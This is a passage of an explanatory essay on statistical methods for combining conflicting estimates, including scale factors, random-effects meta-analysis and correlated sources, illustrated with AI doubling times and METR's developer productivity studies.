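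Leaving CDF out avoids this but requires a judgement made after seeing the results. The Particle Data Group admits that its criteria for calling some data more reliable are sometimes "quite subjective". It also cites the physicist Barry Taylor's finding that, when data conflict this way, the main body of data is fairly often wrong and the outlier right. Taylor concluded that the choice of data matters more than the choice of averaging procedure.

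### Objections to scaling

An overconfident source keeps its influence after scaling. Suppose source A in the doubling-time example states an error of 0.02 instead of 0.10, without any better data. It then has 94% of the weight and pulls the average down to 4.1 months. The cutoff falls to 0.13, so only A and B determine the scale factor, which is 5.5. The interval becomes 3.3 to 5.1 months, well short of B's 7. Scaling can make up for an average's error being too small, but it doesn't move the average. Physicists try to deal with such sources before averaging by checking how each experiment arrived at its error. Analysts of AI progress can do the same, for instance by checking whether a stated error covers the choice of tasks.

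In a related objection, Costello and Watts argue that if many small disturbances cause the missing error, their variances should be added to the stated ones. Multiplying assumes that a source with a large stated error has missed more error than a source with a small one. It also adjusts the data to fit the assumption of a single true value, when a large Q is evidence against that assumption. The group replies that scaling expresses ignorance, because the experiments do not yet allow a precise answer, and readers can see this from the size of S. That defence is fair when there is one true value, as with the mass of a particle. It is weaker for AI doubling times, which may differ from one kind of task to another.

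With few sources, R is a poor estimate of the true factor. If the errors are normal and every source understates its own by the same factor, five sources with an R of 2.5 are compatible with a true factor from 1.5 to 7.2. With 100 sources, R would usually be within 14% of the true factor. When the understatement is large, a scaled 95% interval contains the true value only about 88% of the time with five sources and about 70% with two. Student's t distribution, which allows for an error estimated from few data, corrects this by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78 for five sources. The interval for the doubling time then runs from 3.4 to 8.1 months.

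Adding sources can also make a scaled interval too narrow. If 50 sources reported 4 months and 50 reported 7 months, all with errors of 0.10, R would be 2.8 but the interval would be only 5.0 to 5.6 months. *Primordial Nucleosynthesis for the New Cosmology* raises this objection when discussing how to combine discrepant data on nuclear reactions, noting that the scale factor does not cancel the shrinkage from adding data points. For cases dominated by systematic error, it recommends multiplying by √Q instead of √(Q/(k − 1)). For the five doubling times, this gives 2.8 to 9.7 months. That interval reflects the scatter of the sources themselves, so it is far too wide if their errors are independent.

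The rule is also lopsided, because the group widens error bars when R is above 1 but never narrows them when R is below 1. Even if five sources state their errors correctly, R exceeds 1 about 41% of the time, and the rule makes their intervals 11% too wide on average. Never narrowing is a convention, but a sensible one. In the W mass average without CDF, R is 0.35, and multiplying the error by R would reduce it from 7.7 MeV to 2.7 MeV. Five independent sources with correct error bars would agree that closely about 3% of the time, so the agreement could easily be luck. Sources can also agree closely because they share errors, and narrowing the interval would then understate the uncertainty even more.

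### Letting each stated error be uncertain

Other methods estimate which sources to trust less. In "errors on errors" models, each stated error s_i is only an estimate of the true error σ_i. *Implementing Errors on Errors* (Mishima and Oda, 2025) shows that two of these models, one by Giulio D'Agostini and one by Glen Cowan, have the same structure. D'Agostini's Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution for the unknown errors. Cowan's treats each stated error as if it came from a few imaginary repeat measurements.

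In both, the ratio s_i²/σ_i² follows a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers, with a shape α and a rate λ. Averaging over the possible values of σ_i makes the probability of the estimate y_i, for a given true value μ, proportional to

(λ + (y_i − μ)²/(2s_i²))^−(α + ½).

This is a Student's t distribution, which has much heavier tails than the normal. Under a normal distribution, a source pulls the combined estimate harder the further away it is. Under the t distribution, the pull is strongest at a distance of √(2λ) stated errors. Beyond that, a source has less influence the more it conflicts with the rest.

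Cowan's version has one setting, ε, roughly the relative uncertainty of a stated error, with α = λ = 1/(4ε²). If ε is 0.5, α and λ equal 1, and a stated error is as reliable as one calculated from three repeat measurements. D'Agostini recommends α = 1.29 and λ = 0.589, so that the ratio of true to stated error has a mean and standard deviation of about 1.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and all values of the logarithm of the doubling time are equally likely at first. Multiplying the five probabilities gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 7.4 months, with a median of 5.0. The most probable value is about 4.3 months, near A, but the probability falls only slowly from there to 6.5 months, near B. This distribution describes the evidence better than a symmetric error bar centred on 5.25, a value that neither A nor B supports.

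A Bayesian hierarchical model instead assumes that each source has its own true value, drawn from a common distribution, and averages over the possible widths of that distribution. With many equally precise sources, the error bar comes out close to the one from the scale factor. When precision varies, the combined estimate can also move. Suppose ten sources each have an error of 1 and an eleventh has an error of 0.32. The eleventh starts with half of the total weight, but its share falls to 15% if the true values vary with a standard deviation of 1. This helps if the precise source is wrong but wastes good data if it is right.

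Both kinds of model require extra assumptions, about ε or about how widely the true values might vary, and five sources provide little evidence about either. Mishima and Oda point out that scaling lacks a clear theoretical foundation. But for the five doubling times, scaling gives an interval of 3.9 to 7.1 months, which is close to the models' intervals, and anyone can check it with a pocket calculator. Scaling requires no theory of why the sources disagree. If an analyst publishes the scale factor next to the average, readers can see that the sources conflict and can divide the widened error by the factor to recover the original error.

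## Modelling real differences between sources

Scaling the error bar still assumes a single true value, and AI doubling times may not have one. Medical researchers face a similar problem, because a treatment can work better in one trial's patients than in another's. They often use a random-effects model, which assumes each source has its own true value and estimates how much those values vary.

### Estimating the spread

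In this model, source i has a true value θ_i, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², which statisticians call the heterogeneity. The source's estimate y_i differs from θ_i by a random error with standard deviation s_i. Each estimate therefore varies around μ with variance s_i² + τ². Here τ² replaces b² in the earlier algebra for omitted errors, but is now estimated from the data.

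DerSimonian and Laird published the most common method of estimating τ² in 1986. It finds the τ² at which the observed Q equals its expected value. With the original weights w_i and their sum W, the earlier identity still holds:

Σw_i(y_i − μ)² = Q + W(ȳ − μ)².

The left side is now k + τ²W on average, because each squared distance averages s_i² + τ². The last term is W times the variance of ȳ, or 1 + τ²Σw_i²/W. Subtracting it leaves an expected Q of k − 1 + τ²(W − Σw_i²/W), so

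τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (W − Σw_i²/W).

If Q is below k − 1, analysts set τ² to zero, and the model reduces to the ordinary weighted average.

For the five doubling times, Q is 25.4 and the denominator is 174.8, so τ² is 0.122 and τ is 0.35. Since e^0.35 is about 1.4, a source's true doubling time typically differs from the central one by a factor of about 1.4.

Many meta-analyses also report I², the share of the variability in the estimates that the stated errors do not explain:

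I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q.

I² is 84% here. It equals 1 − 1/R², where R is the Birge ratio, so the two carry the same information. I² does not measure the size of the real differences between sources. If all five sources halved their stated errors and kept their estimates, I² would rise to 96%, while τ would only move from 0.35 to 0.37. τ is more useful to a forecaster because it is on the same scale as the estimates.

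Five sources are too few to estimate τ precisely. One 95% interval for τ contains every value for which Q, recalculated with the variances s_i² + τ², lies within its central 95% range. This interval runs from 0.16 to 1.2, so a source's true value could typically differ from the centre by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4.

### More equal weights

The random-effects average has the same form as before, with new weights:

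μ̂ = Σw_i* y_i / Σw_i*, where w_i* = 1/(s_i² + τ²).

| Source | Stated error | Share of weight, τ = 0 | Share of weight, τ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 39% | 24% |
| B | 0.10 | 39% | 24% |
| C | 0.20 | 10% | 19% |
| D | 0.25 | 6% | 17% |
| E | 0.25 | 6% | 17% |

The weights become more equal because even a perfect measurement of A's doubling time would give only one of the many true values that μ averages over. No source can have a weight above 1/τ², which is 8.2 here, and A's weight is already 7.6. The average barely changes, from 5.25 months to 5.20.

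This ceiling limits how far an overconfident source can pull the average. In the earlier example, cutting A's stated error to 0.02 lowered the ordinary average to 4.1 months. In the random-effects model, A gets only 25% of the weight and the average stays at 5.2 months.

The same ceiling gives poor studies more weight. Suppose A and B were combined with twenty sources with errors of 0.25. With τ at 0.35, the joint share of A and B would drop from 38% to 12%. This is reasonable if the twenty are sound, since they cover twenty more settings. But if they are small studies that were published because their results were striking, the average takes on their bias.

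*Methods to calculate uncertainty in the estimated overall effect size* (Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) describes a compromise by Henmi and Copas. It keeps the ordinary weighted average, which gives more weight to large studies, but calculates its variance from the random-effects model. This makes the estimate less sensitive to publication bias than the random-effects average, but less precise. For the doubling times, a simple version gives 5.25 months with an interval of 3.5 to 7.9, and its standard error is 18% larger than that of the random-effects average.

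Another option is to base the weights on sample size alone. Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2019), in *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analysis*, added this method to their comparison after finding that inverse-variance weights generally gave unacceptable bias for one common measure of effect. For that measure, a study's stated error depends partly on its own estimate, much as a count of cosmic rays that happens to be low gets a small stated error.

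Analysts still have to judge the quality of each study, because none of these weights reflects it directly. A study with an unrepresentative set of tasks can have a smaller error than a carefully designed one.

### The Hartung–Knapp correction

The usual 95% interval for the mean is μ̂ ± 1.96/√Σw_i*, or 3.7 to 7.4 months for the doubling times. It is still too narrow when k is small, because it treats the estimated τ² as exact. With few sources, the estimate can easily be too low by chance, which wrongly narrows the interval.

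Mathur (2025) notes in *Meta-analysis with Jeffreys priors* that the median meta-analysis of healthcare treatments published by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, includes only three studies. According to Veroniki and colleagues, the usual interval's coverage can be as low as 65% with two or three studies and an I² of 90%.

Hartung and Knapp, and independently Sidik and Jonkman, proposed a correction. It first calculates

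q = Σw_i*(y_i − μ̂)²/(k − 1),

and then uses the interval

μ̂ ± t_(k−1) √(q/Σw_i*),

where t_(k−1) is the multiplier from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, again 2.78 for five sources. The factor √q is the Birge ratio again, now calculated after τ² has entered the weights.

van Aert and Jackson explain why this works better. The usual interval requires every total variance s_i² + τ² to be correct. The Hartung–Knapp interval only requires the variances to be in the right proportions, because q corrects their overall size.

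For the doubling times, q is 1.12 and the interval is 3.1 to 8.7 months. Nearly all of the widening comes from the t multiplier. The Paule–Mandel method, which chooses τ² so that q is exactly 1, raises τ to 0.38 but leaves the interval almost unchanged.

Hartung–Knapp intervals usually perform well in simulations. Mathur tested meta-analyses of 2 to 20 studies under a wide range of conditions. When the true values followed a normal distribution, the intervals had coverage above 94% in 80% of the scenarios, and rarely below about 93%. Coverage fell somewhat when the true values were highly variable and skewed. Veroniki and colleagues report coverage as low as 85% for rare events. They also cite a check of 920 Cochrane meta-analyses, where 45% had a statistically significant effect under the usual method and 35% under Hartung–Knapp.

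The main drawback is that the corrected interval can be very wide. With two sources the t multiplier is 12.7, so the interval is 6.5 times as wide as the usual one when τ² is above zero. Mathur tested a Bayesian alternative that uses a Jeffreys prior, a starting distribution derived from the model itself. For yes-or-no outcomes and five or fewer studies, its intervals were on average 51% narrower than Hartung–Knapp intervals, and their coverage was usually at least as good. But coverage dropped to between 89% and 93% for continuous outcomes with so few studies and large heterogeneity, which is closer to the situation with the doubling times.

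#### When the correction narrows the interval

The Hartung–Knapp interval can also be narrower than the usual one. This happens when √q is below 1.96/t_(k−1), which is 0.71 for five sources. In the W boson average without CDF, √q is 0.35, so the Hartung–Knapp interval would be half as wide as the usual one.

Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung-Knapp modification for random-effects meta-analysis*, found that the DerSimonian–Laird version of the correction narrowed the interval in 340 (25%) of 1,376 Cochrane meta-analyses with at least three studies. The estimate of τ² was zero in all but ten of those 340. The researchers had set aside seven meta-analyses in which two studies reported identical results, because q is then zero and the interval has no width.

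A narrower interval is not necessarily wrong. When τ² was estimated at zero, the correction widened the interval about as often as it narrowed it, and coverage is an average over both cases. But an analyst who adopts the correction because the usual interval is too narrow will find it hard to defend an even narrower one.

The proposed safeguard replaces q with max(1, q), so the correction never reduces the standard error. The Particle Data Group follows the same rule and does not shrink error bars. Jackson and colleagues warn that the safeguard makes intervals too wide on average, so real effects are harder to detect, and with two studies the loss of power is severe. The safeguard still seems worthwhile for AI forecasts, since close agreement can come from shared errors.

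Veroniki and colleagues tentatively recommend Hartung–Knapp as the standard method for five or more studies and suggest comparing at least two or three methods when there are fewer than ten studies.

### The average and the next setting

All the intervals so far are for μ, the mean of the true values. Someone who wants the doubling time for a new kind of task needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the distance between the new true value and the mean:

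μ̂ ± t √(τ² + 1/Σw_i*).

The traditional choice is k − 2 degrees of freedom, which makes t 3.18 and gives an interval from 1.5 to 18 months. Veroniki and colleagues prefer k − 1, which gives 1.8 to 15 months. They reason that when τ² is zero, the mean and the new true value are the same number, so the intervals for the two should match.

| Calculation | 95% range (months) | What the range is for |
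|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted average | 4.6 to 5.9 | One doubling time shared by all five sources, if their stated errors are complete |
| Usual random-effects interval | 3.7 to 7.4 | The mean of the true doubling times, if τ is known to be 0.35 |
| Hartung–Knapp | 3.1 to 8.7 | The same mean, allowing for having only five sources |
| Prediction interval | 1.5 to 18 | The true doubling time in a new setting of the same kind |

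If μ and τ were known exactly, the last range would be 2.6 to 10.3 months. It is wider because five sources are too few to estimate either one precisely.

In the earlier example of 50 sources reporting 4 months and 50 reporting 7, the random-effects interval for the mean is 5.0 to 5.6 months, as narrow as the scaled interval. That width is reasonable for the mean. The prediction interval is 3.1 to 8.9 months, which includes both groups. Adding more sources would further narrow the interval for the mean, but the prediction interval would never become much narrower.

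A treatment can therefore work on average and still fail in a new setting. Veroniki and colleagues cite a study of Cochrane meta-analyses with a statistically significant average effect and a τ² above zero. In more than 70% of these meta-analyses, the prediction interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

Language models differ in the same way. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, had models make choices for an imaginary user and varied the user's attitude to risk. They also stated that the user had no colour preference, so choices between red and blue should have stayed the same. Almost none of the 40 colour questions showed a sizeable shift for two of the five models, but more than four-fifths did for two others. The average effect is clearly above zero, but it is weak evidence about whether a sixth model would have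 the problem.

Prediction intervals depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In simulations cited by Veroniki and colleagues, the intervals were accurate only when I² was above 30% and the studies were similar in size. Otherwise, coverage was as low as 78%. Prediction intervals also assume that the new setting comes from the same population as the old ones, so five doubling times for programming tasks would not justify a prediction interval for robotics.

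The estimates alone cannot show whether τ² reflects real differences or errors that the sources left out, since either would cause the same scatter. If there is only one doubling time and the extra scatter is error, the prediction interval is far too wide and the Hartung–Knapp interval is the relevant one. Deciding between the two explanations requires knowing how the sources made their measurements.

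### METR's developer trial

With a single study, Q provides no information about τ because there is no scatter between results to measure. Analysts usually report the study's own interval, which covers the effect in other settings only if τ is zero.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had done so by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer.

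An independent analyst later asked what the trial implies about the average effect across many possible trials of early-2025 AI. The trial alone could not provide τ, so the analyst estimated it from collections of randomised trials in medicine and economics. Typical values on the logarithmic scale were 0.22 for medicine and 0.31 for economics.

A rough calculation, which assumes that all effects were equally likely beforehand, shows how much τ matters. A slowdown of 19% is 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, and METR's interval implies a stated error of 0.08. If τ is zero, the chance that AI slows programmers down on average is about 99%. If τ is 0.22, the error in using the trial's result to estimate the average effect rises to √(0.08² + 0.22²), or 0.23, and the chance falls to 77%. If τ is 0.31, it falls to 71%.

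The full reanalysis also allowed for uncertainty in τ and tried several priors (starting assumptions about μ and τ). The chance of an average slowdown was 66% with a vague prior, 72% with a prior based on economic trials, and 77% to 79% with priors based on medical trials. Even the narrowest range for the true effect in a new trial, which came from a medical prior, ran from 50% less time to 143% more.

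For the original programmers and their tasks, the estimated slowdown fell by only a percentage point or two, and a slowdown remained very likely. The reanalysis is therefore consistent with METR's result, but it weakens the inference from those sixteen programmers to programmers in general, which drops from near certainty to odds of roughly two or four to one.

#### Are medicine and economics a fair comparison?

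Borrowing τ is accepted practice. Veroniki and colleagues note that medical statisticians have published priors for it, which are most useful when a meta-analysis has few studies. But those priors are specific to the type of outcome and the treatments compared. The reanalysis instead applied a spread from other fields to the time programmers spend on tasks, and a difference of 0.22 may be large for one outcome and small for another.

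AI trials probably vary more than medical trials, which reviewers combine in one meta-analysis because the treatments and patients are already similar. "Using AI" can mean accepting suggested lines of code or handing over a whole task, and the tools change within months. An earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), had programmers write a simple web server as quickly as possible with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. That task has little in common with maintaining a large project one has known for years. The analyst also thought the borrowed spread was probably too small, for a similar reason.

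Another weakness of the economic prior is that it comes from only six meta-analyses with 33 distinct studies. A better prior would come from many trials of AI tools in software work. Until those exist, the range of 66% to 79% is best read as showing how much the probability depends on τ. A larger τ would bring the probability closer to 50%.

### METR's later measurements

The trial tested AI tools from the first half of 2025, so it would not be a guide to current tools even if τ were known exactly. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and eventually covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers,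 it estimated a cut of 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

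Entering METR's three estimates into the DerSimonian–Laird formula gives a τ of about 0.14, less than in medicine. This is weak evidence that AI trials vary little, because all three estimates come from one organisation using one basic design, and ten programmers took part twice. The figure also doesn't separate differences between people from improvements in the tools.

Effects vary within the second experiment too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save substantial time, and 25% for the programmer who benefited most. A trial with a different mix of tasks or people could easily have found a different average.

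Surveys suggest much larger gains. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. METR doubts the size of these gains, since participants in the first trial had overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimate, reported the smallest gains.

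By November, METR was comparing AI models with each other. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. No group worked without AI, so this figure cannot be pooled with the 2025 slowdown.

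METR's broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the progress of a whole company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

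## Shared data and shared bias

Random-effects models drop the assumption of a single true value, but they still treat the sources' errors as independent. Sources that share data, tasks or methods, as METR's productivity trials do, tend to have errors in the same direction.

### What correlated sources are worth

Suppose k sources each have a standard error of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Each estimate then has the form

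y_i = μ + c + e_i,

where c is an error common to all the sources, with variance ρs², and e_i is the source's own error, with variance (1 − ρ)s². Averaging shrinks only the second part, so the variance of the average is

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/k = s²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k.

Independent sources would give s²/k. The effective number of sources is the number of independent ones that would make the average equally precise:

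k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Five sources with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent sources. As the number of sources grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so adding more sources with the same correlation can't raise it above 2.

| Correlation | 5 sources | 20 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
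| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The same factor, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, reduced Qiu's 100 mathematics problems to the equivalent of about 13. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general case and called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found that a group of dependent experts is worth the same number of independent experts or fewer.

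An analyst who ignores the correlation becomes more overconfident as sources are added. When ρ is 0.5, a nominal 95% interval for the average contains the true value 74% of the time with five sources, 45% with 20 and 22% with 100. Coverage falls because each added source makes the average only slightly more accurate, while the stated error shrinks much faster.

Correlation also changes the best weights when sources differ in precision. In the example of five doubling times, A has a stated error of 0.10 and D of 0.25. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best average of the two gives A 105% of the weight and D −5%. D's weight is negative because D tends to be even higher than A when A is too high, so a D above A is a reason to revise A downwards. Few analysts would rely on a negative weight, since the correlation is usually a guess. But even with the best weights, D adds almost nothing,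 because the combined error is 0.099, compared with 0.10 for A alone.

### Errors that leave no scatter

If every source is too low by the same amount, the average is too low by that amount too, and the distances from the estimates to the average don't change. Q, the Birge ratio and τ² depend only on those distances, so they can't be used to detect the bias. If all five doubling times were 30% too short, Q would still be 25.4 and τ would still be 0.35. The prediction interval would have the same width on the logarithmic scale, but it would be too low.

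If the stated errors already include the shared part, a low Q can be a weak sign of correlation between sources. Q then averages (k − 1)(1 − ρ), which is 2 for five sources with a correlation of 0.5, instead of the 4 expected if they were independent. But a test that flags Q only when it falls in the lowest 5% of values expected from independent sources would detect this correlation just 16% of the time. A low Q can also come from luck or from overly cautious error bars.

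Very close agreement can even be a reason for less confidence. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups in which a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt is 94% after three unanimous witnesses but only 59% after ten, and no number of unanimous witnesses raises it to 95%. Even if the suspect is guilty, ten identifications in a row are so unlikely in a fair line-up that a biased one becomes the better explanation.

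This reversal happens only because honest witnesses often fail to pick out the culprit. Agreement among very accurate sources is unsurprising. But if ten forecasters with wide error bars gave nearly identical doubling times, that would be a reason to check whether they had used the same data.

Researchers can measure a shared bias when they know the outcomes. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections. The typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most reported margins of error implied. Nominal 95% intervals contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls. The paper's model separated the error shared by all polls in an election from the remaining scatter, and the shared error averaged about 2 points in size.

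That puts ρ near 0.5, by a rough calculation. If the common errors follow a normal distribution, an average size of 2 points implies a standard deviation of 2.5, so ρ is about 2.5²/3.5², or 0.51. Each election had about seven polls, so their average was worth roughly 1.7 independent polls.

Different pollsters struggle to reach the same groups of people and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote, so their polls can share errors. On average across all the elections, polls favoured neither party, so pollsters could not have corrected these errors by subtracting a constant. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) notes that adding more surveys often cannot remove such errors, which limits how far a forecaster should rely on polls over other evidence. Forecasters of AI progress have far fewer than 608 comparable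 outcomes from which to estimate ρ.

### Overlap in the evidence on AI

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines where the public evidence comes from. The record runs to 12 August 2026 and contains 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, from 16 sources. METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the events, or 73.2%. The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the sources' squared shares, is 0.542. Its inverse is 1.85, so the record is as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally.

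That figure resembles the effective number of sources defined above, but the two match only if estimates from the same source share all their error and estimates from different sources share none. In that case, a plain average of 71 equally precise estimates with this mix of sources would be equivalent to 1.85 independent estimates. If errors within a source had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be equivalent to 3.6 independent estimates, and with a correlation of 0.1, to 15. Errors shared between sources would lower all of these numbers. Costa did not estimate the correlation, so the audit shows a risk of correlated error but not how large that correlation is.

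Costa also selected the sample and says that it is not a census. Costa chose it partly to suit a planned analysis that would have related METR's horizons to the computing power used in training, so METR was likely to have a large share from the start. The 52 METR events also appear to be a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, with both horizons taken from the same fitted curve. Counting one horizon per system would reduce METR's share to 58% and raise the figure of 1.85 to about 2.9.

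Costa does not fault METR for the concentration, and says METR's documentation of its own limitations made the audit possible. No other long-running programme tests the same systems. If one did, analysts could estimate the bias specific to METR's methods.

Any trend fitted to METR's horizons relies on METR's tasks and human working times. An error in those times that changes every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. More generally, if two estimates each have standard error s and their errors have correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2s²(1 − ρ), so shared error makes comparisons more accurate but averages less accurate. If the percentage error in the working times grows with task length, it does not cancel. If the longest recorded times are overestimates, as METR thinks likely, every trend fitted to the horizons is too steep.

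Scores that developers report can share a bias even if the developers never exchange data. Each developer chooses the prompts, tools and computing budget for its own tests, and has a commercial reason to choose ones that raise its scores. Averaging scores across developers would not remove this shared upward bias.

Experts may reach similar views because they have all studied the same trend charts. Clemen (1987) analysed this kind of dependence in *Combining Overlapping Information*. In a simple version, four-fifths of each expert's information comes from a shared chart and one-fifth is private. The correlation between their errors is then 0.8, and a plain average of ten experts is only as informative as 1.2 independent experts. An analyst who also has the chart can raise this to 2.8 by counting the chart once and adding the ten private contributions, but this requires knowing how much weight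 each expert gave the chart. Without that knowledge, a large panel can look like strong evidence, and members of AI forecasting panels have sometimes erred in the same direction.

On many forecasting platforms, people can see the crowd's forecast before they enter their own. If everyone moves halfway towards the displayed average, the spread of forecasts halves, but their average and its error stay the same. An analyst who estimates that error from the spread will report half as much error as before. Collecting forecasts before showing the crowd's view avoids this problem, but forecasters may still rely on the same charts.

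### Grouping results by study or laboratory

When several results come from each study, a multilevel model can estimate how much they resemble each other. Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, combined 195 accuracy scores for programs that classify the sentiment of tweets. The scores came from 20 studies, which contributed between 2 and 39 each. In the three-level model, result i from study j is

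y_ij = μ + u_j + v_ij + e_ij.

Here u_j is the study's distance from the overall mean, v_ij is the result's distance from its study's mean, and e_ij is sampling error. About 71% of the variance was between studies and 29% was within them, with almost none due to sampling error. The average accuracy was 80%, with a 95% interval of 75% to 85%.

Two results from the same study therefore have a correlation of about 0.71. If each study had about ten results, the 195 results would give about as much information as 27 independent ones. Treating all 195 as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 78% to 82%.

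The model assumes that the 20 studies are independent, and it cannot detect a flaw in the measure they all use. Rohde and colleagues warn that overall accuracy is often misleading when some sentiments are much more common than others. If 80% of the tweets in a collection are positive, a program that labels every tweet positive is 80% accurate. Adding more studies with the same flaw would narrow the interval around a misleading estimate.

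A multilevel model also requires the analyst to describe how the results depend on each other. Robust variance estimation relaxes this requirement. Hedges, Tipton and Johnson introduced it to meta-analysis in *Robust variance estimation in metaregression with dependent effect size estimates* (2010). For a weighted average, the squared error is approximately

Σ_j [Σ_i w_ij(y_ij − ȳ)]² / W²,

where j runs over the groups, i over the results in a group, and W is the sum of all the weights. The method adds up the weighted deviations within each group before squaring them. Deviations in the same direction therefore reinforce each other, as they should if the results share an error.

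According to lecture slides by Hedges (2010), *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates*, the method works when the errors are correlated, as when two estimates use the same participants, and when the true values are correlated, as when one laboratory runs several similar studies. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021) explain in *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation* that the analyst still chooses a working model of the dependence to set the weights. A poor choice makes the average less precise, but the error bar remains valid if there are enough groups. They recommend a model that allows for both kinds of dependence as a first choice in many applications.

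The main limitation is the number of groups. The 2010 paper suggests that the method may be accurate with as few as 20 to 40 studies, and Hedges reported good coverage in some simulations with only ten. *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2015) adjusts the method for smaller collections, but no adjustment can fully make up for having too few groups.

Suppose that A, C and E in the doubling-time example come from one laboratory and B and D from another. The formula gives an error of 0.21, and the simple correction for having two groups raises it to 0.29. With the t multiplier of 12.7 for two groups, the 95% interval runs from four days to more than 17 years. If all five came from one laboratory, their weighted deviations would add up to zero, and the method could not estimate the error. Pustejovsky and Tipton also assume that estimates from different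 studies are uncorrelated, so their method would miss errors common to both laboratories even with many more results.

With so few groups, leaving out one laboratory at a time is more informative. Dropping the first raises the ordinary weighted average from 5.25 to 7.2 months, and dropping the second lowers it to 4.0, so the answer depends heavily on which laboratory is right. The check cannot show which one is right, and it misses any bias they share. It also could not compare sources for the time horizons in Costa's record, because METR supplied all of them.

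### Judging the size of a bias

The remaining option is to add a term for the bias and judge its likely size. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues did this in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009) for eight studies of injections that stop pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial. For each study, they listed how it fell short of an ideal version of itself, and then how that ideal version failed to match the question they wanted to answer. The first list might include poorly matched groups of patients, and the second might include a different dose.

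Four assessors then marked a range for the size of each bias, which they thought was twice as likely as not to contain the true value. The researchers shifted each study's estimate by the expected bias and added the uncertainty about the bias to its variance. The combined odds ratio moved from 0.28, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.46, to 0.25, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.56. The variance of the combined estimate almost tripled, but the evidence that the injections work remained strong. The largest study lost the most influence because its small stated error had accounted only for chance.

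This method treats biases in different studies as independent. Turner and colleagues thought they were probably positively correlated, in which case the adjustment is too small. A bias common to all the sources needs its own term, added after the averaging. If b is now the standard deviation of that common bias, the total variance is

1/Σw_i* + b²,

where w_i* are the random-effects weights. More sources reduce the first term but leave the second untouched.

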